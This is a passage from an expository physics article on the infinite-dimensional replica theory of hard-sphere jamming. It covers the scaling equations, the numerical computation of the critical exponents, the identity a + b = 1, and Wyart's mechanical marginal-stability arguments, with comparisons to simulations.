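where J goes from 1 on the left to 0 on the right. Inserting this form into the flow equation turns every term into a power of y times a function of t:

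| Term | Power of y |
|---|---|
| Change of ĵ with y | −2 |
| Step, H(−h)/γ | −2 |
| Drift, with hĵ' | −2 |
| Diffusion, ĵ'' | 2b − c − 3 |
| Square, (ĵ')² | 2b − c − 3 |

All the powers agree if 2b − c − 3 = −2, which again gives b = (1 + c)/2.

Other values of b fail. If b were larger, the last two terms would outgrow the rest, leaving J'' = (c/2)(J')². Its solutions are constants and logarithms, neither of which can level off at 1 on one side and 0 on the other. If b were smaller, the last two terms would disappear as y grows, and the only remaining solution with the right limits would be the step H(−t), which has no smooth transition.

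The width is easier to see in the perceptron, a related model from the theory of neural networks, which Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2017) studied in *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems*. The task in their version is to find a point on a high-dimensional sphere that satisfies many random inequalities, much as spheres in a packing must not overlap. The overlap q measures how similar two solutions are, and 1 − q plays the role of Δ. In these variables the matching region has width √(1 − q). Since 1 − q scales as y^(−κ), the width scales as y^(−κ/2), so b = κ/2 = (1 + c)/2, as before.

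### The equations for J and p1

With this value of b, the powers of y cancel and the flow equation for ĵ becomes an ordinary differential equation:

(c/2) J'' = −[b − cH(−t)] t J' + J − H(−t) + (c²/4)(J')²,

J(−∞) = 1, J(+∞) = 0.

From here on, primes on J and p1 denote derivatives with respect to t. The equation is nonlinear because of the term (J')². It does not contain the density or γ∞, and b follows from c, so c is the only free parameter. The solution approaches both limits very quickly. Parisi and Zamponi give the leading behaviour as exp(−bt²/c) for J on the right and exp(−(b − c)t²/c) for 1 − J on the left.

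Charbonneau and colleagues reported one solution for each c. Parisi and Zamponi later noted that the equation has a discrete family of solutions. Only one of these can arise from the flow, so their proof has to single it out.

The equation for p1 comes from the flow of P̂ in the same way. Gaps in the matching region are so small that e^h is effectively 1. After inserting P̂ = y^a p1(t), every term contains the factor y^(a−1), which drops out:

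(c/2) p1'' = [a − cH(−t)] p1 + [b − cH(−t)] t p1' − (c²/2)(p1 J')'.

This equation is linear in p1, so any multiple of a solution is also a solution. J is a known function that enters through the force it adds in the matching region. The exponent a, introduced earlier as the growth rate of a peak, appears here as a coefficient.

### How the two ends select a

Far to the right, J vanishes and the second derivative of a power law is negligible, so the equation reduces to a p1 + b t p1' = 0, whose solution is t^(−a/b). Far to the left, where H(−t) is 1, the equation reduces to (a − c) p1 + (b − c) t p1' = 0, whose solution is |t|^((c−a)/(b−c)). These exponents are the −α and θ that the matching requires.

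However, a second-order equation has two independent solutions at each end. The second grows roughly as exp(bt²/c) on the right and as exp((b − c)t²/c) on the left. This growth cannot match a distribution that stays finite, so the second solution must be absent at both ends.

Suppose we start far to the left with the power law alone. The equation then determines p1 everywhere, up to a constant factor. On the right, p1 is usually a mixture of the power law and the growing solution. Even a tiny amount of the growing solution ruins the result, because exp(bt²/c) exceeds 10^18 at t = 5 for the value of c in the sphere problem. This amount depends on a and is exactly zero only for special values of a.

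This is an eigenvalue problem, like finding the frequencies of a guitar string. A string held at only one end could vibrate at any frequency, but holding both ends restricts it to a discrete set. Similarly, there can be more than one special value of a for p1. But P̂ is proportional to a probability density, so p1 must be positive everywhere, which only one value, a(c), allows for each c.

There is no reason to expect a simple formula for a(c), because a depends on the solution of the equation over the whole range of t, whereas b came from comparing powers of y. Urbani (2024), in *Statistical physics of complex systems*, connects the scaling solution to self-similar solutions of the second kind. In problems of this type, at least one exponent cannot be found by comparing powers and instead follows from the requirement that an acceptable solution exists.

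### The condition that fixes c

The derivation so far allows any c between 0 and 1. It has used nothing from the closure except the assumption that γ is a power law. Differentiating the closure twice gives the last condition.

Differentiating 1/γ = yM − ∫M dz with respect to y gives −γ̇/γ² = yṀ, because the two terms containing M itself cancel. A second expression for Ṁ comes from the definition of M. One differentiates the integral, replaces the derivatives of P̂ and L by their flow equations, and integrates by parts. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

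Ṁ = −(φ̂/2)(γ̇/y) ∫ e^h P̂ (L'')² dh.

The two expressions must be equal. Both contain the factor γ̇/y, and dividing by it gives

1 = (φ̂/2) ∫ e^h P̂ F² dh, where F = −γL''.

L'' is the curvature of L, so F is the stiffness of a pair as a fraction of the full spring stiffness 1/γ. F is 1 for a pair well inside contact and 0 for a pair well apart.

The division is allowed only where γ̇ is not zero. With a finite number of levels, γ(y) is piecewise constant, so the condition does not follow. The condition therefore depends on the continuous hierarchy of fullRSB. Charbonneau and colleagues also calculated the replicon directly and found that it is proportional to the difference between the two sides of this equation at the innermost level. The equation thus expresses phase-space marginal stability.

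At large y, F is 1 for touching pairs and 0 for separated ones, so the integral in the condition reduces to the area under p0, which must equal 2/φ̂. This is the value that made the number of contacts per sphere exactly 2d. The matching region adds only its height times its width, a term of order y^(a−b) that vanishes as y grows. The condition cannot fix c because its leading part involves p0, which no scaling argument can determine.

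A second differentiation removes this obstacle. The condition holds at every level, so its derivative with respect to y is zero. Using the flow equations and integrating by parts once more gives

∫ e^h P̂ (F')² dh = (2y/γ) ∫ e^h P̂ F²(1 − F) dh.

Both integrands vanish wherever F is constant at 0 or 1. The touching and separated pairs, which dominated the first condition, do not contribute at leading order, and only pairs in the matching region remain.

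In that region, F becomes a function of t alone:

f(t) = H(−t) + (c/2) J''(t).

(This f is a stiffness fraction, not the contact force in P(f).) The step in H and a jump in J'' at t = 0 cancel, so f passes continuously from 1 to 0. The remaining task is to count powers of y. Each derivative with respect to h contributes a factor y^b/√γ∞, so the left-hand side gains y^(2b)/γ∞. On the right, 2y/γ becomes 2y^(1+c)/γ∞. The other factors are the same on both sides, and 2b = 1 + c, so y and γ∞ disappear:

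D = 2N, where D = ∫ p1 (f')² dt and N = ∫ p1 f²(1 − f) dt.

The condition on c is D = 2N. For a trial value of c, one solves for J, finds a(c) and p1, and computes the two integrals. D generally differs from 2N, so one adjusts c until they agree. The equation for p1 does not determine its constant factor, but this does not matter because the factor multiplies both sides equally.

The density φ̂ has also disappeared, so the exponents are the same for every jammed packing that the theory describes. They do not depend on the construction with m copies either. *Following the evolution of glassy states under external perturbations* (2015) reports a calculation that follows a glass state under compression up to the jamming point and leads to the same scaling equations and exponents. Franz and colleagues found the same equations for the perceptron, in other variables. Urbani's lecture notes (2018),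 in *Statistical Physics of glassy systems*, contain a short derivation for that model. The general form of this last condition is misprinted there, with a first derivative of f where the second derivative belongs.

### What the conditions leave open

A plot of a against c illustrates the identity. The equation for p1 gives a curve, a(c), that rises with c, and the identity corresponds to the falling straight line a = (1 − c)/2. The curve and the line cross at one point. The condition D = 2N, which compares two integrals, also determines a point on the curve. The identity means that these two points coincide.

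The derivation gives no reason for a + b to equal 1. Selecting a(c) does not involve D or N, and a does not appear explicitly in the condition D = 2N.

Franz and colleagues had an indirect argument for the identity before 2026. They approached jamming in the perceptron from the other side of the transition, where the inequalities can no longer all hold at once. On that side, the power laws of jamming apply only down to a certain value of 1 − q, below which a different scaling solution takes over. They estimated this crossover in two ways, by joining the two solutions and from the known behaviour of the pressure. The two estimates agree only if a = 1 − κ/2, which is the same as a + b = 1. This argument relies on the second scaling solution as well as the equations for J and p1. Franz and colleagues thought that a proof from the jamming equations alone must be possible in principle, but they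 did not have one.

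## Solving the equations and checking the sum

A computer finds a, b and c by trying one value of c after another. Each trial goes through the same steps:

1. Choose c and set b = (1 + c)/2.
2. Solve the nonlinear equation for J, which must go from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right, and calculate f(t) = H(−t) + (c/2)J''.
3. Insert J into the linear equation for p1 and find the value of a for which p1 follows the right power law at both ends.
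4. Calculate the integrals N and D.
5. If N/D is not 1/2, change c and start again.

The sum a + b plays no part in the search, so checking it at the end is a real test.

### Finding J and p1 for one value of c

A computer can solve a second-order equation step by step if it knows the function's value and slope at one point, but for J we know only the limits at the two ends. Charbonneau and colleagues used a shooting method, which means guessing the missing information, solving the equation up to the other end and correcting the guess. For example, one can start far to the right, where J is a constant times a known function that decays slightly faster than exp(−bt²/c), and guess the constant. If the guess is wrong, J moves away from 1 on the left instead of levelling off there.

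The range of t has to be wide enough, especially on the left, where J approaches its limit more slowly. For the value of c in the sphere problem, the factor exp(−bt²/c), which dominates the decay of J on the right, is about 3 × 10^(−19) at t = 5. The corresponding factor for 1 − J on the left, exp(−(b − c)t²/c), is still about 2 × 10^(−8) at t = −5. The second derivative of J also jumps by 2/c, about 4.8, at t = 0. A program that steps across this jump will smooth it out, so it is safest to solve the two halves separately and join J and its slope at zero.

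Shooting can also converge to the wrong branch, one of the extra solutions that Parisi and Zamponi noted in 2026. J still has the correct limits on these branches, so checking the two ends won't reveal the mistake. The stiffness fraction f will, because it drops below zero on some interval, whereas it stays between 0 and 1 on the correct branch.

For p1, one can choose a trial value of a, start far to the left with the power law |t|^θ, and integrate to the right. Small errors at the start have little effect because the unwanted solution shrinks as t approaches 0. Beyond t = 0 that solution grows very rapidly, so the behaviour of p1 at the right-hand end is sensitive to a. If a is slightly too large, p1 turns upwards and grows without limit, while if it is slightly too small, p1 becomes negative and falls steeply.

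These opposite failures make it possible to find a by bisection. The method starts with one value of a that is too large and one that is too small, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the answer. Seventeen halvings reduce an interval of width 0.1 to less than a millionth.

A wrong c is harder to spot because J and p1 behave properly at any trial value of c. The error shows up only in the ratio N/D.

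### A simplified model with J = 0

Charbonneau and colleagues first tried the method on a toy model. They set J to zero and let γ(y) equal y^(−c) at every level, instead of only at large y. The flow equation then describes random walkers whose position is the rescaled gap z = h y^c. Walkers at negative z move randomly, more and more slowly as y grows. Those that cross to positive z drift away and do not return, so walkers become sparse near z = 0. This thinning produces the power law |z|^θ.

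Without J, the equation for p1 loses its last term, and known functions solve it on each side of zero. Requiring that the two pieces meet at t = 0 with the same height and slope gives a single equation for a:

(a/√b) · Γ((1 + α)/2) / Γ(1 + α/2) = ((c − a)/√(b − c)) · Γ((1 − θ)/2) / Γ(1 − θ/2),

where α and θ depend on a, b and c as before. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For c = 0.5, and therefore b = 0.75, a bisection on this equation begins as follows:

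| Trial a | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.592 | 0.689 | a too small |
| 0.40 | 0.616 | 0.514 | a too large |
| 0.39 | 0.604 | 0.596 | a too large |
| 0.385 | 0.598 | 0.641 | a too small |

The answer lies between 0.385 and 0.39. Charbonneau and colleagues, who applied the bisection to p1 itself, obtained 0.38923. They also gave the value for c = 0.4, which makes it possible to check the sum at two points:

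| c | b = (1 + c)/2 | a | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.29110 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38923 | 1.139 |

So a + b is not always 1. In the toy model it rises with c and passes through 1 near c = 0.406, but nothing in the model fixes c at that value. With J = 0, f is a step function, so f(1 − f) is zero everywhere and N is zero. The step's infinite slope makes D infinite, so the condition D = 2N cannot hold for any c.

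Charbonneau and colleagues also remark that, as the gamma functions suggest, a is not a simple rational function of c. Their fit, a ≈ 0.53c + 0.49c², is accurate to about two digits, which is too imprecise to test the identity.

To test the scaling analysis, they solved the toy model's flow equation directly for c = 1/2, starting from a flat distribution. At large y the rescaled curves matched the calculated p1. The height at z = 0 decreased as y^(a−c), falling to 77% of its value each time y grew tenfold. Other starting distributions lead to the same scaling near zero.

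### The exponents from the full equations

With the real J, a is slightly smaller than in the toy model. At c = 0.41574, for instance, the toy model would give a = 0.306 and a sum of 1.014. The force described by J lowers a by about 0.014, which brings the sum to 1.

The search over c ends at these values:

| Exponent | Value | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.41574 | N/D = 1/2 |
| b | 0.70787 | (1 + c)/2 |
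| a | 0.29213 | power laws of p1 at both ends |
| α | 0.41269 | a/b |
| θ | 0.42311 | (c − a)/(b − c) |
| κ | 1.41574 | 1 + c |

The precision depends on how finely the computer divides the t axis and where it cuts the axis off. Charbonneau and colleagues estimated the error at one unit in the last digit, which they considered conservative. Recalculating θ from the rounded values of a, b and c gives 0.42313 instead of 0.42311 because of rounding. When a + b = 1, θ changes almost six times as fast as c, so five digits of c are too few to give five digits of θ.

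With errors of this size in a and b, the sum is within 0.00002 of 1. In the toy model, raising c by 0.01 near the solution raises a + b by about 0.014. If the full equations respond similarly, the value of c that satisfies the integral condition N/D = 1/2 is within roughly 0.00001 of the value at which a + b = 1.

### Solving the whole hierarchy directly

All the exponents above depend on the scaling ansatz. Even a very precise solution of the equations for J and p1 cannot show that the full theory ever reaches the scaling regime. Charbonneau and colleagues therefore also solved the original equations without assuming any scaling.

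They worked at jamming, with a scaled density φ̂ of 10, high enough to be sure that jammed packings exist in the theory and low enough for the program to work well. Because a computer cannot handle infinitely many levels or an infinite range of y, they used a finite number of levels, k, and set a largest value of y. They spaced the levels evenly on a logarithmic scale.

They first checked that these two limits did not distort the result. With y up to 100, they compared k = 20, 50 and 100 and found that 100 levels were as good as infinitely many. Then they kept 100 levels and moved the cutoff from 50 to 100 to 200. Δ(y) deviated from the expected power law only near the cutoff, and the deviation moved outwards in proportion as the cutoff increased. (The program also converged very slowly in that region. Charbonneau and colleagues left it unfinished, since the analysis did not depend on it.)

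For the main test they used 100 levels and a cutoff of 10,000, so neighbouring levels differed by about 10% in y. At large y, γ was a straight line when plotted against y^(−c), with coefficient γ∞ ≈ 0.080, and Δ was a straight line when plotted against y^(−1−c), with a coefficient of about 0.023. These values agree with the definition of γ, which requires the second coefficient to be c/(1 + c) times the first.

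The functions also matched. As y grew, the rescaled ĵ approached the J from the shooting method, which is good evidence that the shooting had found the right branch. In the matching region, the rescaled P̂ agreed with the calculated p1. That region is very narrow at large y. At y = 10,000, one unit of t corresponds to a gap h of only 0.0004.

This calculation supports the ansatz but is a much weaker test of the sum, because the plots used the exponents already found from J and p1 and would look the same if a were off by one in the fifth digit. The evidence for a + b = 1 to five digits comes only from the scaling equations.

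### What the digits can and cannot establish

If the sum were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the chance of it landing within 0.00002 of 1 by accident would be 4 in 100,000. Such estimates tend to be too low, because people notice many kinds of coincidence. *A Cautionary Example Relating to the Interpretation of Numerical Results* (2021) puts the chance that a random answer matches an integer to six or seven digits at about one in a million, but points out that a match with π, √2 or another familiar number would seem just as meaningful.

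This objection is weak for a + b, because the sum was predicted before it was computed. Wyart had already derived the relation α = 1/(2 + θ) by a mechanical argument, and given b = (1 + c)/2, that relation holds only if a + b = 1. The calculation could have contradicted this prediction, but it didn't. In a 2015 talk in Kyoto, *Exact computation of the critical exponents of the jamming transition*, Zamponi described the computed exponents as "consistent with" the mechanical relations, which is about as strong a claim as a numerical result can support.

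Even hundreds of millions of matching digits do not prove an identity. *Failed attempt to disproof the Riemann Hypothesis* (2009) describes an infinite sum, due to the brothers Jonathan and Peter Borwein, that agrees with a whole number to about 500 million decimal places but does not equal it. The nth term is a certain number multiplied by n, rounded down to a whole number and divided by 2^n. The number being multiplied is about 0.0000000006 larger than 640,320. Rounding down removes this excess completely from the first 1.6 billion terms, and by then 2^n has almost 500 million digits.

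The Borweins designed their example to be misleading, and nobody would expect to find one like it in the equations of jamming. Still, mathematicians who search for identities by computer distinguish numerical agreement from proof. *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023) presents formulas, most of which agree with the constants to at least 100 digits, and treats them as possible false positives until someone proves them. Testing whole families of formulas adds confidence, because many rough checks together can be convincing if a pattern continues to hold for new values of a parameter.

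There are few further ways to test the jamming identity. Varying the parameter c doesn't help, because the identity holds only at the value fixed by the integral condition. The perceptron doesn't provide a separate test either, because it leads to the same equations for the matching region. Parisi and Zamponi had found, but never published, that the sum is also 1 for a p1 that changes sign once. The only other check was to calculate more digits, and in 2026 they had Claude write a program for this before they asked it for a proof.

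Most physicists would have bet that the identity was true long before it was proved in 2026. They would have relied on what *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that an extreme coincidence in mathematics has a good reason behind it. The principle has guided research well, but it may be false in general. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* considers the possibility that some true statements are coincidences with no efficient proof, and that mathematicians rarely meet them because they avoid looking where no reason seems likely. Until the proof, nothing ruled out that a + b = 1 was such a coincidence.

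Neither the principle nor any number of matching digits explains why a + b = 1. Zamponi told Live Science that the group was "quite bothered" by failing to prove the relation, although none of them had reason to doubt the numbers.

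## The mechanical argument that predicts the same relations

In 2012, when replica calculations still used 1RSB and gave the wrong exponents for small gaps and weak forces, Wyart predicted a relation between the two exponents. The argument uses only force balance, Pythagoras' theorem and some counting. Wyart considered pushing apart two touching spheres in a finished packing. If this could make the packing denser, the packing was not stable.

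### Opening a weak contact

In *Stability at Random Close Packing*, Wyart (2012) considers N frictionless hard spheres in a box whose walls press inwards. Hard spheres store no energy, so the only relevant energy is the pressure times the volume of the box. Any motion that shrinks the box lowers this energy, so it will happen unless something blocks it.

Because the packing is isostatic, breaking one contact frees exactly one motion, called a floppy mode. Suppose we push the two spheres of one contact apart by a distance s and keep every other contact closed. This determines the path of every sphere in the box. The motion is usually extended, meaning distant spheres move about as far as the two we pushed.

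The energy changes for two reasons. The two spheres press on each other with a force f, so separating them takes work fs, and the box expands. But all the other spheres slide around their neighbours as they move. If two touching spheres slid past each other in straight lines by a distance u, their centres would end up about u²/2σ further apart, by Pythagoras' theorem. To stay in contact they have to move closer together by that amount, which lets the box shrink a little. In an extended motion u is about s, and the number of contacts is proportional to N. Writing f̄ for the average contact force and A for a constant of order 1, we get

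E(s) = f s − A N f̄ s²/σ.

For small s the first term is larger and the box expands. The energy is back to its starting value at

s* = (f/f̄) σ/(AN),

and beyond s* the packing is denser than it was at the start.

The motion may not get that far. Many pairs of spheres are almost touching, and when one of these gaps closes, the new contact blocks the motion at some distance s_c. The packing is stable against opening the original contact if s_c is smaller than s*, but it can collapse into a denser arrangement if s_c is larger.

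The weakest contact is the most dangerous one, because s* is proportional to f. How weak is it? Since P(f) goes as f^θ, the fraction of contacts with a force below f goes as f^(1+θ). The weakest of roughly N contacts is where this fraction equals 1/N, so

f_min ~ f̄ N^(−1/(1+θ)) and s* ~ σ N^(−1−1/(1+θ)).

This treats the forces as independent random numbers, which Wyart expected to be approximately true. The same reasoning gives the smallest gap. The number of gaps below h goes as h^(1−α), so the first new contact forms at

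s_c ~ σ N^(−1/(1−α)).

For s_c to stay below s* in a large packing, 1/(1−α) must be at least 1 + 1/(1+θ). Rearranging gives Wyart's stability bound:

α ≥ 1/(2 + θ).

A larger α means more tiny gaps, which stop the motion early. A larger θ means fewer weak contacts, so the packing needs fewer tiny gaps.

To see how sharp the bound is, take θ = 0.42311 and ignore the constants. In a packing of 1,000 spheres, the weakest force is then about 0.8% of the average, and s* is about eight millionths of a diameter. The table shows s_c divided by s* for three values of α:

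| α | 1,000 spheres | 1,000,000 spheres | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.6 | 44 | the new contact forms too late |
| 0.41269 | 1.0 | 1.0 | marginal |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.016 | the new contact forms early |

When α is 0.30 or 0.50, the ratio moves further from 1 as the packing grows, so even a small difference in α determines whether a very large packing is stable. The ratio stays the same only at the replica value of α.

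### From a bound to an equation

Stability alone allows any α above the bound. Getting α = 1/(2 + θ) requires assuming marginal stability, meaning that packings are only just stable. The argument for this assumption is based on how packings form.

Wyart first considered a packing that violates the bound. Opening the weakest contact then leads to a new contact at s_c, well beyond s*, with a force much larger than f_min. Closing this new contact is like pushing two spheres apart with that force, which in an isostatic packing changes forces everywhere by a similar amount. Many of the weakest contacts would then need to pull, which hard spheres cannot do, so these contacts open. Each opening creates another contact and another disturbance. The resulting avalanche rearranges a finite fraction of the packing and continues until the bound holds.

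So a packing under compression goes through large avalanches while it violates the bound and stops rearranging soon after it satisfies it. This suggests that packings end up close to equality. The picture is plausible, but it does not rule out overshooting.

Müller and Wyart (2014), in *Marginal Stability in Structural, Spin and Electron Glasses*, give a second argument that α cannot be strictly larger than 1/(2 + θ), at least for packings under slowly increasing shear. If it were, contacts would open one at a time without setting off any others. Müller and Wyart estimate how much extra stress it takes to open the next contact and how much the packing deforms when it opens. The deformation from one opening is smaller than the stress step by a factor of N, so when the stress changes by a finite amount, the total deformation from all the openings is only of order 1/N. Real packings deform by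 a finite amount, so most of the deformation must come from avalanches of many openings. These avalanches are impossible if α exceeds the bound, so α must equal 1/(2 + θ).

This argument assumes the finite deformation and relies on every contact affecting every other one equally, whatever the distance. Where contacts do not affect each other equally, a packing or solid can be more stable than its bound requires. Müller and Wyart mention soft solids such as foams, where a local rearrangement has less effect further away. A similar bound exists for these materials, but in simulations they do not saturate it. Marginal stability is a well-supported assumption for hard spheres, but it does not hold for every disordered solid. When Wang, Shang and colleagues (2022) compare the two theories in *Experimental observations of marginal criticality in granular materials*, they credit replica theory with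 definite exponents and the mechanical analysis with inequalities.

### Local and extended motions

The 2012 argument also assumes that opening a weak contact moves the whole packing, just as opening a typical one does. Lerner, Düring and Wyart (2013), in *Low-energy non-linear excitations in sphere packings*, checked this in simulations by calculating the floppy mode of each contact. They found that for many weak contacts, opening the contact moves only a few spheres by much and hardly moves the rest.

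A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A disc is squeezed between two neighbours, one on its left and one on its right, that sit slightly higher and press it down onto a third disc. If the lines to the two neighbours are tilted by 2 degrees, the contact below carries only 7% of the force in each of the other two contacts. Lifting the disc off the lower contact is a local buckling motion. It pushes the neighbours apart by a few hundredths of the distance the disc travels, so the rest of the packing barely moves. Once the disc has passed the line between its neighbours, they push it further up.

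A contact can therefore be weak for two reasons. From the formula for E(s), the force f measures how quickly the box expands as the contact starts to open. The expansion is slow if distant spheres hardly move. It is also slow if they do move but their outward and inward motions almost cancel. Lerner and colleagues describe the first effect with a number b, the size of the distant motion, and the second with a number W, which measures how strongly that motion is coupled to compression. Both are about 1 for a typical contact, and

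f/f̄ ~ b W.

The probability of a small b goes as b^θ_l, where l stands for local, and the probability of a small W goes as W^θ_e, where e stands for extended. If b and W are independent, as they roughly were in the simulations, the smaller exponent determines P(f) at weak forces. In three dimensions the smaller exponent is θ_l, so measuring P(f) alone gives no information about θ_e.

The bound from 2012 remains correct for extended motions, with θ_e in place of θ. Local motions lead to a different bound. Only a few spheres slide around their neighbours, so the second term of E(s) no longer contains the factor N, and s* is about bσ. The distant gaps close by only bs when the contact opens by s, so the new contact forms at about h_min/b, where h_min is the smallest gap. Stability requires h_min/b to be smaller than bσ even for the smallest b in the packing, which is about N^(−1/(1+θ_l)). The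 two bounds are then

α ≥ 1/(2 + θ_e) and α ≥ (1 − θ_l)/2.

In the simulations, both held as equalities to within the numerical error.

If both relations are exact equalities, α determines two force exponents. The replica value α = 0.41269 gives θ_e = 1/α − 2 = 0.42311 and θ_l = 1 − 2α = 0.17462. θ_e is the θ of the replica theory. Charbonneau and colleagues made this comparison in 2014 and found no buckling in their solution. They suggested that local motions disappear in high dimension, as rattlers do.

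DeGiuli, Lerner and colleagues (2014), in *The force distribution affects vibrational properties in hard sphere glasses*, give a reason for this. A local motion requires a few contacts to hold a sphere almost in a straight line. A sphere has about 2d contacts in d dimensions, so this arrangement becomes unlikely when d is large. The share of rattlers falls exponentially with d, and the share of local motions may do the same. This explanation is plausible but is not a derivation. The comparison between the two theories depends on it to identify the θ of the replica theory with θ_e.

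### How soft motions enlarge the cages

The second relation, κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ), describes spheres that still have some room to move. DeGiuli and colleagues derived it by treating a hard-sphere glass near jamming as a network of springs. Two neighbours that keep colliding across an average gap h push each other apart with an average force of about k_B T/h, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The stiffness of the contact, the rate at which this force changes with the gap, is about k_B T/h². Stiffness is therefore proportional to the square of the force, so a contact with a tenth of the typical force has only a hundredth of the typical stiffness.

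Near jamming, the typical gap scales as 1/p, so the typical stiffness scales as p². If springs of this stiffness held each sphere separately, the mean squared displacement Δ would fall as p^(−2), as it does in a crystal. In a disordered packing, Δ is larger because the spheres can move collectively in ways that meet little resistance. The derivation counts these motions in four steps. In these steps, θ is the extended exponent, and frequencies are relative to the typical frequency.

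1. Remove the weakest contacts, a fraction q of the total. Since the packing is almost isostatic, each removal frees about one motion. By the power law for weak forces, the strongest of the removed contacts has a relative force of q^(1/(1+θ)) and a relative stiffness of q^(2/(1+θ)).

2. Put the contacts back. The freed motions now stretch them, which costs a little energy. Each motion spreads over the whole packing, and a fraction q of the contacts resists it, so its squared frequency is ω² ~ q × q^(2/(1+θ)) = q^((3+θ)/(1+θ)).

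3. Add up the displacements. Heat makes a mode with squared frequency ω² contribute p^(−2)/ω² to Δ. A fraction q of such modes contributes p^(−2) q/ω², which is p^(−2) (ω²)^(−2/(3+θ)). The lower the frequency, the larger the contribution, so the softest modes dominate.

4. Find the lowest frequency. Spheres that press on each other can slip sideways, much as a ruler bends when we push on its ends. This effect lowers ω² by an amount proportional to the typical force divided by the typical stiffness, which goes as 1/p. Stability requires ω² to be at least about 1/p before this reduction, and marginal stability means that the softest modes are right at this limit.

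Inserting ω² ~ 1/p into the result of step 3 gives

Δ ~ p^(−2) × p^(2/(3+θ)), and therefore κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ).

DeGiuli and colleagues obtained the same scaling with effective medium theory, an approximation that replaces the random network with a regular lattice of adjusted springs.

An earlier version of the argument, by Brito and Wyart, gave all contacts the same stiffness and predicted κ = 3/2. The replica value of 1.41574 was close but clearly different. DeGiuli and colleagues, who had received the replica preprint, set out to explain the difference. Their relation for κ was therefore not a blind prediction, although the one for α was. They did not adjust any number to make κ fit, because the correction follows from the abundance of weak contacts.

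The marginality in step 4 is also a separate assumption. It concerns small vibrations of a network whose contacts stay the same, while the bound on α concerns contacts that open and close. A packing could conceivably be marginal in one sense but not the other.

### The algebra behind the identity

In the replica theory, α = a/b, θ = (c − a)/(b − c) and κ = 1 + c = 2b. Multiplying κ by 1 + α = (a + b)/b gives

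a + b = κ(1 + α)/2.

The sum a + b is a simple combination of two measurable exponents, κ for cages and α for gaps. DeGiuli and colleagues noted that the two mechanical relations together imply κ = 2/(1 + α). In the replica theory, this equation is equivalent to a + b = 1.

In fact either mechanical relation is enough by itself. Using c = 2b − 1 to eliminate c, we find 2 + θ = (1 − a)/(1 − b). The relation α = 1/(2 + θ) then becomes

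a(1 − a) = b(1 − b), or (a − b)(1 − a − b) = 0.

Since a is smaller than b, the second factor must be zero. The relation for κ reduces in the same way to (1 − b)(1 − a − b) = 0, and b is smaller than 1, so again a + b = 1. In the replica theory, then, each relation holds if and only if a + b = 1, which means that either both hold or neither does. The mechanical theory, by contrast, needs two assumptions of marginality to derive them.

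Now suppose that a + b = 1. Then b = 1 − a and c = 2b − 1 = 1 − 2a, which makes b − c equal to a. All the physical exponents follow from a:

- α = a/(1 − a)
- θ = (1 − 3a)/a = 1/a − 3
- κ = 2 − 2a

The mechanical relations follow by substitution. Since 2 + θ = (1 − a)/a, the inverse 1/(2 + θ) equals a/(1 − a), which is α. Since 3 + θ = 1/a, the expression 2 − 2/(3 + θ) equals 2 − 2a, which is κ.

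With a = 0.29213 the formulas give these values:

| Exponent | From a alone | Published in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.70787 | 0.70787 |
| c | 0.41574 | 0.41574 |
| α | 0.41269 | 0.41269 |
| θ | 0.42313 | 0.42311 |
| κ | 1.41574 | 1.41574 |

The small difference in θ is again due to rounding.

The formulas also limit the values the exponents can take. Weak forces are scarce only if θ is positive, which requires a to be below 1/3. The derivation of κ requires very soft contacts to be abundant, so θ must be below 1 and a must be above 1/4. Within these limits, α lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and κ between 4/3 and 3/2. The mechanical theory cannot narrow these ranges further. In the 2015 talk in Kyoto, Zamponi said that only one exponent remained undetermined. The replica theory determines it through the condition D = 2N.

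### What was at stake

The two theories have very different starting points:

| | Mechanical argument | Replica theory |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | any finite d, without local motions if d is large | infinite d |
| Contacts per sphere | assumes 2d | derives 2d |
| Power laws | assumes them for gaps and forces | derives them from the scaling ansatz |
| Marginal stability | assumes it, because of how packings form | derives it from fullRSB |
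| Result | two relations | values of all three exponents |

Each has a weak point that the other does not share. The replica theory depends on the replica method and on a fullRSB solution whose existence nobody has proved. The mechanical argument consists of estimates that ignore constants, and it assumes that the floppy modes of the weakest extended contacts are as large as those of typical ones. Wyart considered what would happen if they were not. If the average squared displacement in a floppy mode went as f^δ, the bound would change to

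α ≥ (1 − δ/2)/(2 + θ − δ/2).

The simple relation requires δ to be exactly zero. Wyart chose this value as the simplest assumption and did not derive it.

Before 2026, the evidence that the two theories agreed was numerical. The five published digits of α and θ, combined with marginal stability, limit δ to about 0.0001 or less but cannot show that it is exactly zero. In the same talk, Zamponi called the two kinds of marginal stability "intimately connected", but the evidence for this connection was that the digits matched. A proof of a + b = 1 would make the connection a consequence of the replica equations, but only in one direction, from phase-space marginality to the mechanical relations. Parisi and Zamponi list the converse as an open problem.

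## Tests in simulated packings and in other models

Computer simulations can measure α, θ and κ without assuming either theory. Simulated packings have two, three or a few more dimensions, so the infinite-dimensional solution was not guaranteed to describe them. It did describe them once researchers learned to separate local from extended motions. The same exponents also appeared in a machine learning problem that involves no packed spheres.

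Solving the scaling equations numerically tests a + b = 1 more precisely than any of these measurements could. In the replica theory the sum equals κ(1 + α)/2, and the most precise estimate of α in 2014 was 0.41 ± 0.03. Even with an exact value of κ, this leaves an uncertainty of 0.02 in the sum, a thousand times larger than that of the numerical solution. The simulations tested the more basic claim that the equations describe packings in low dimensions.

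### Cage sizes in three to eight dimensions

For the 2014 paper, Charbonneau and colleagues measured how the cages shrink as pressure rises. They simulated 8,000 equal hard spheres in three, four, six and eight dimensions, slowly growing the spheres in a low-density fluid until it became a glass. Then they held the density fixed, tracked the spheres' mean squared displacement until it levelled off, and took Δ from that plateau. They left out the rattlers, which they identified by compressing each glass almost to jamming and looking for spheres with fewer than d + 1 contacts.

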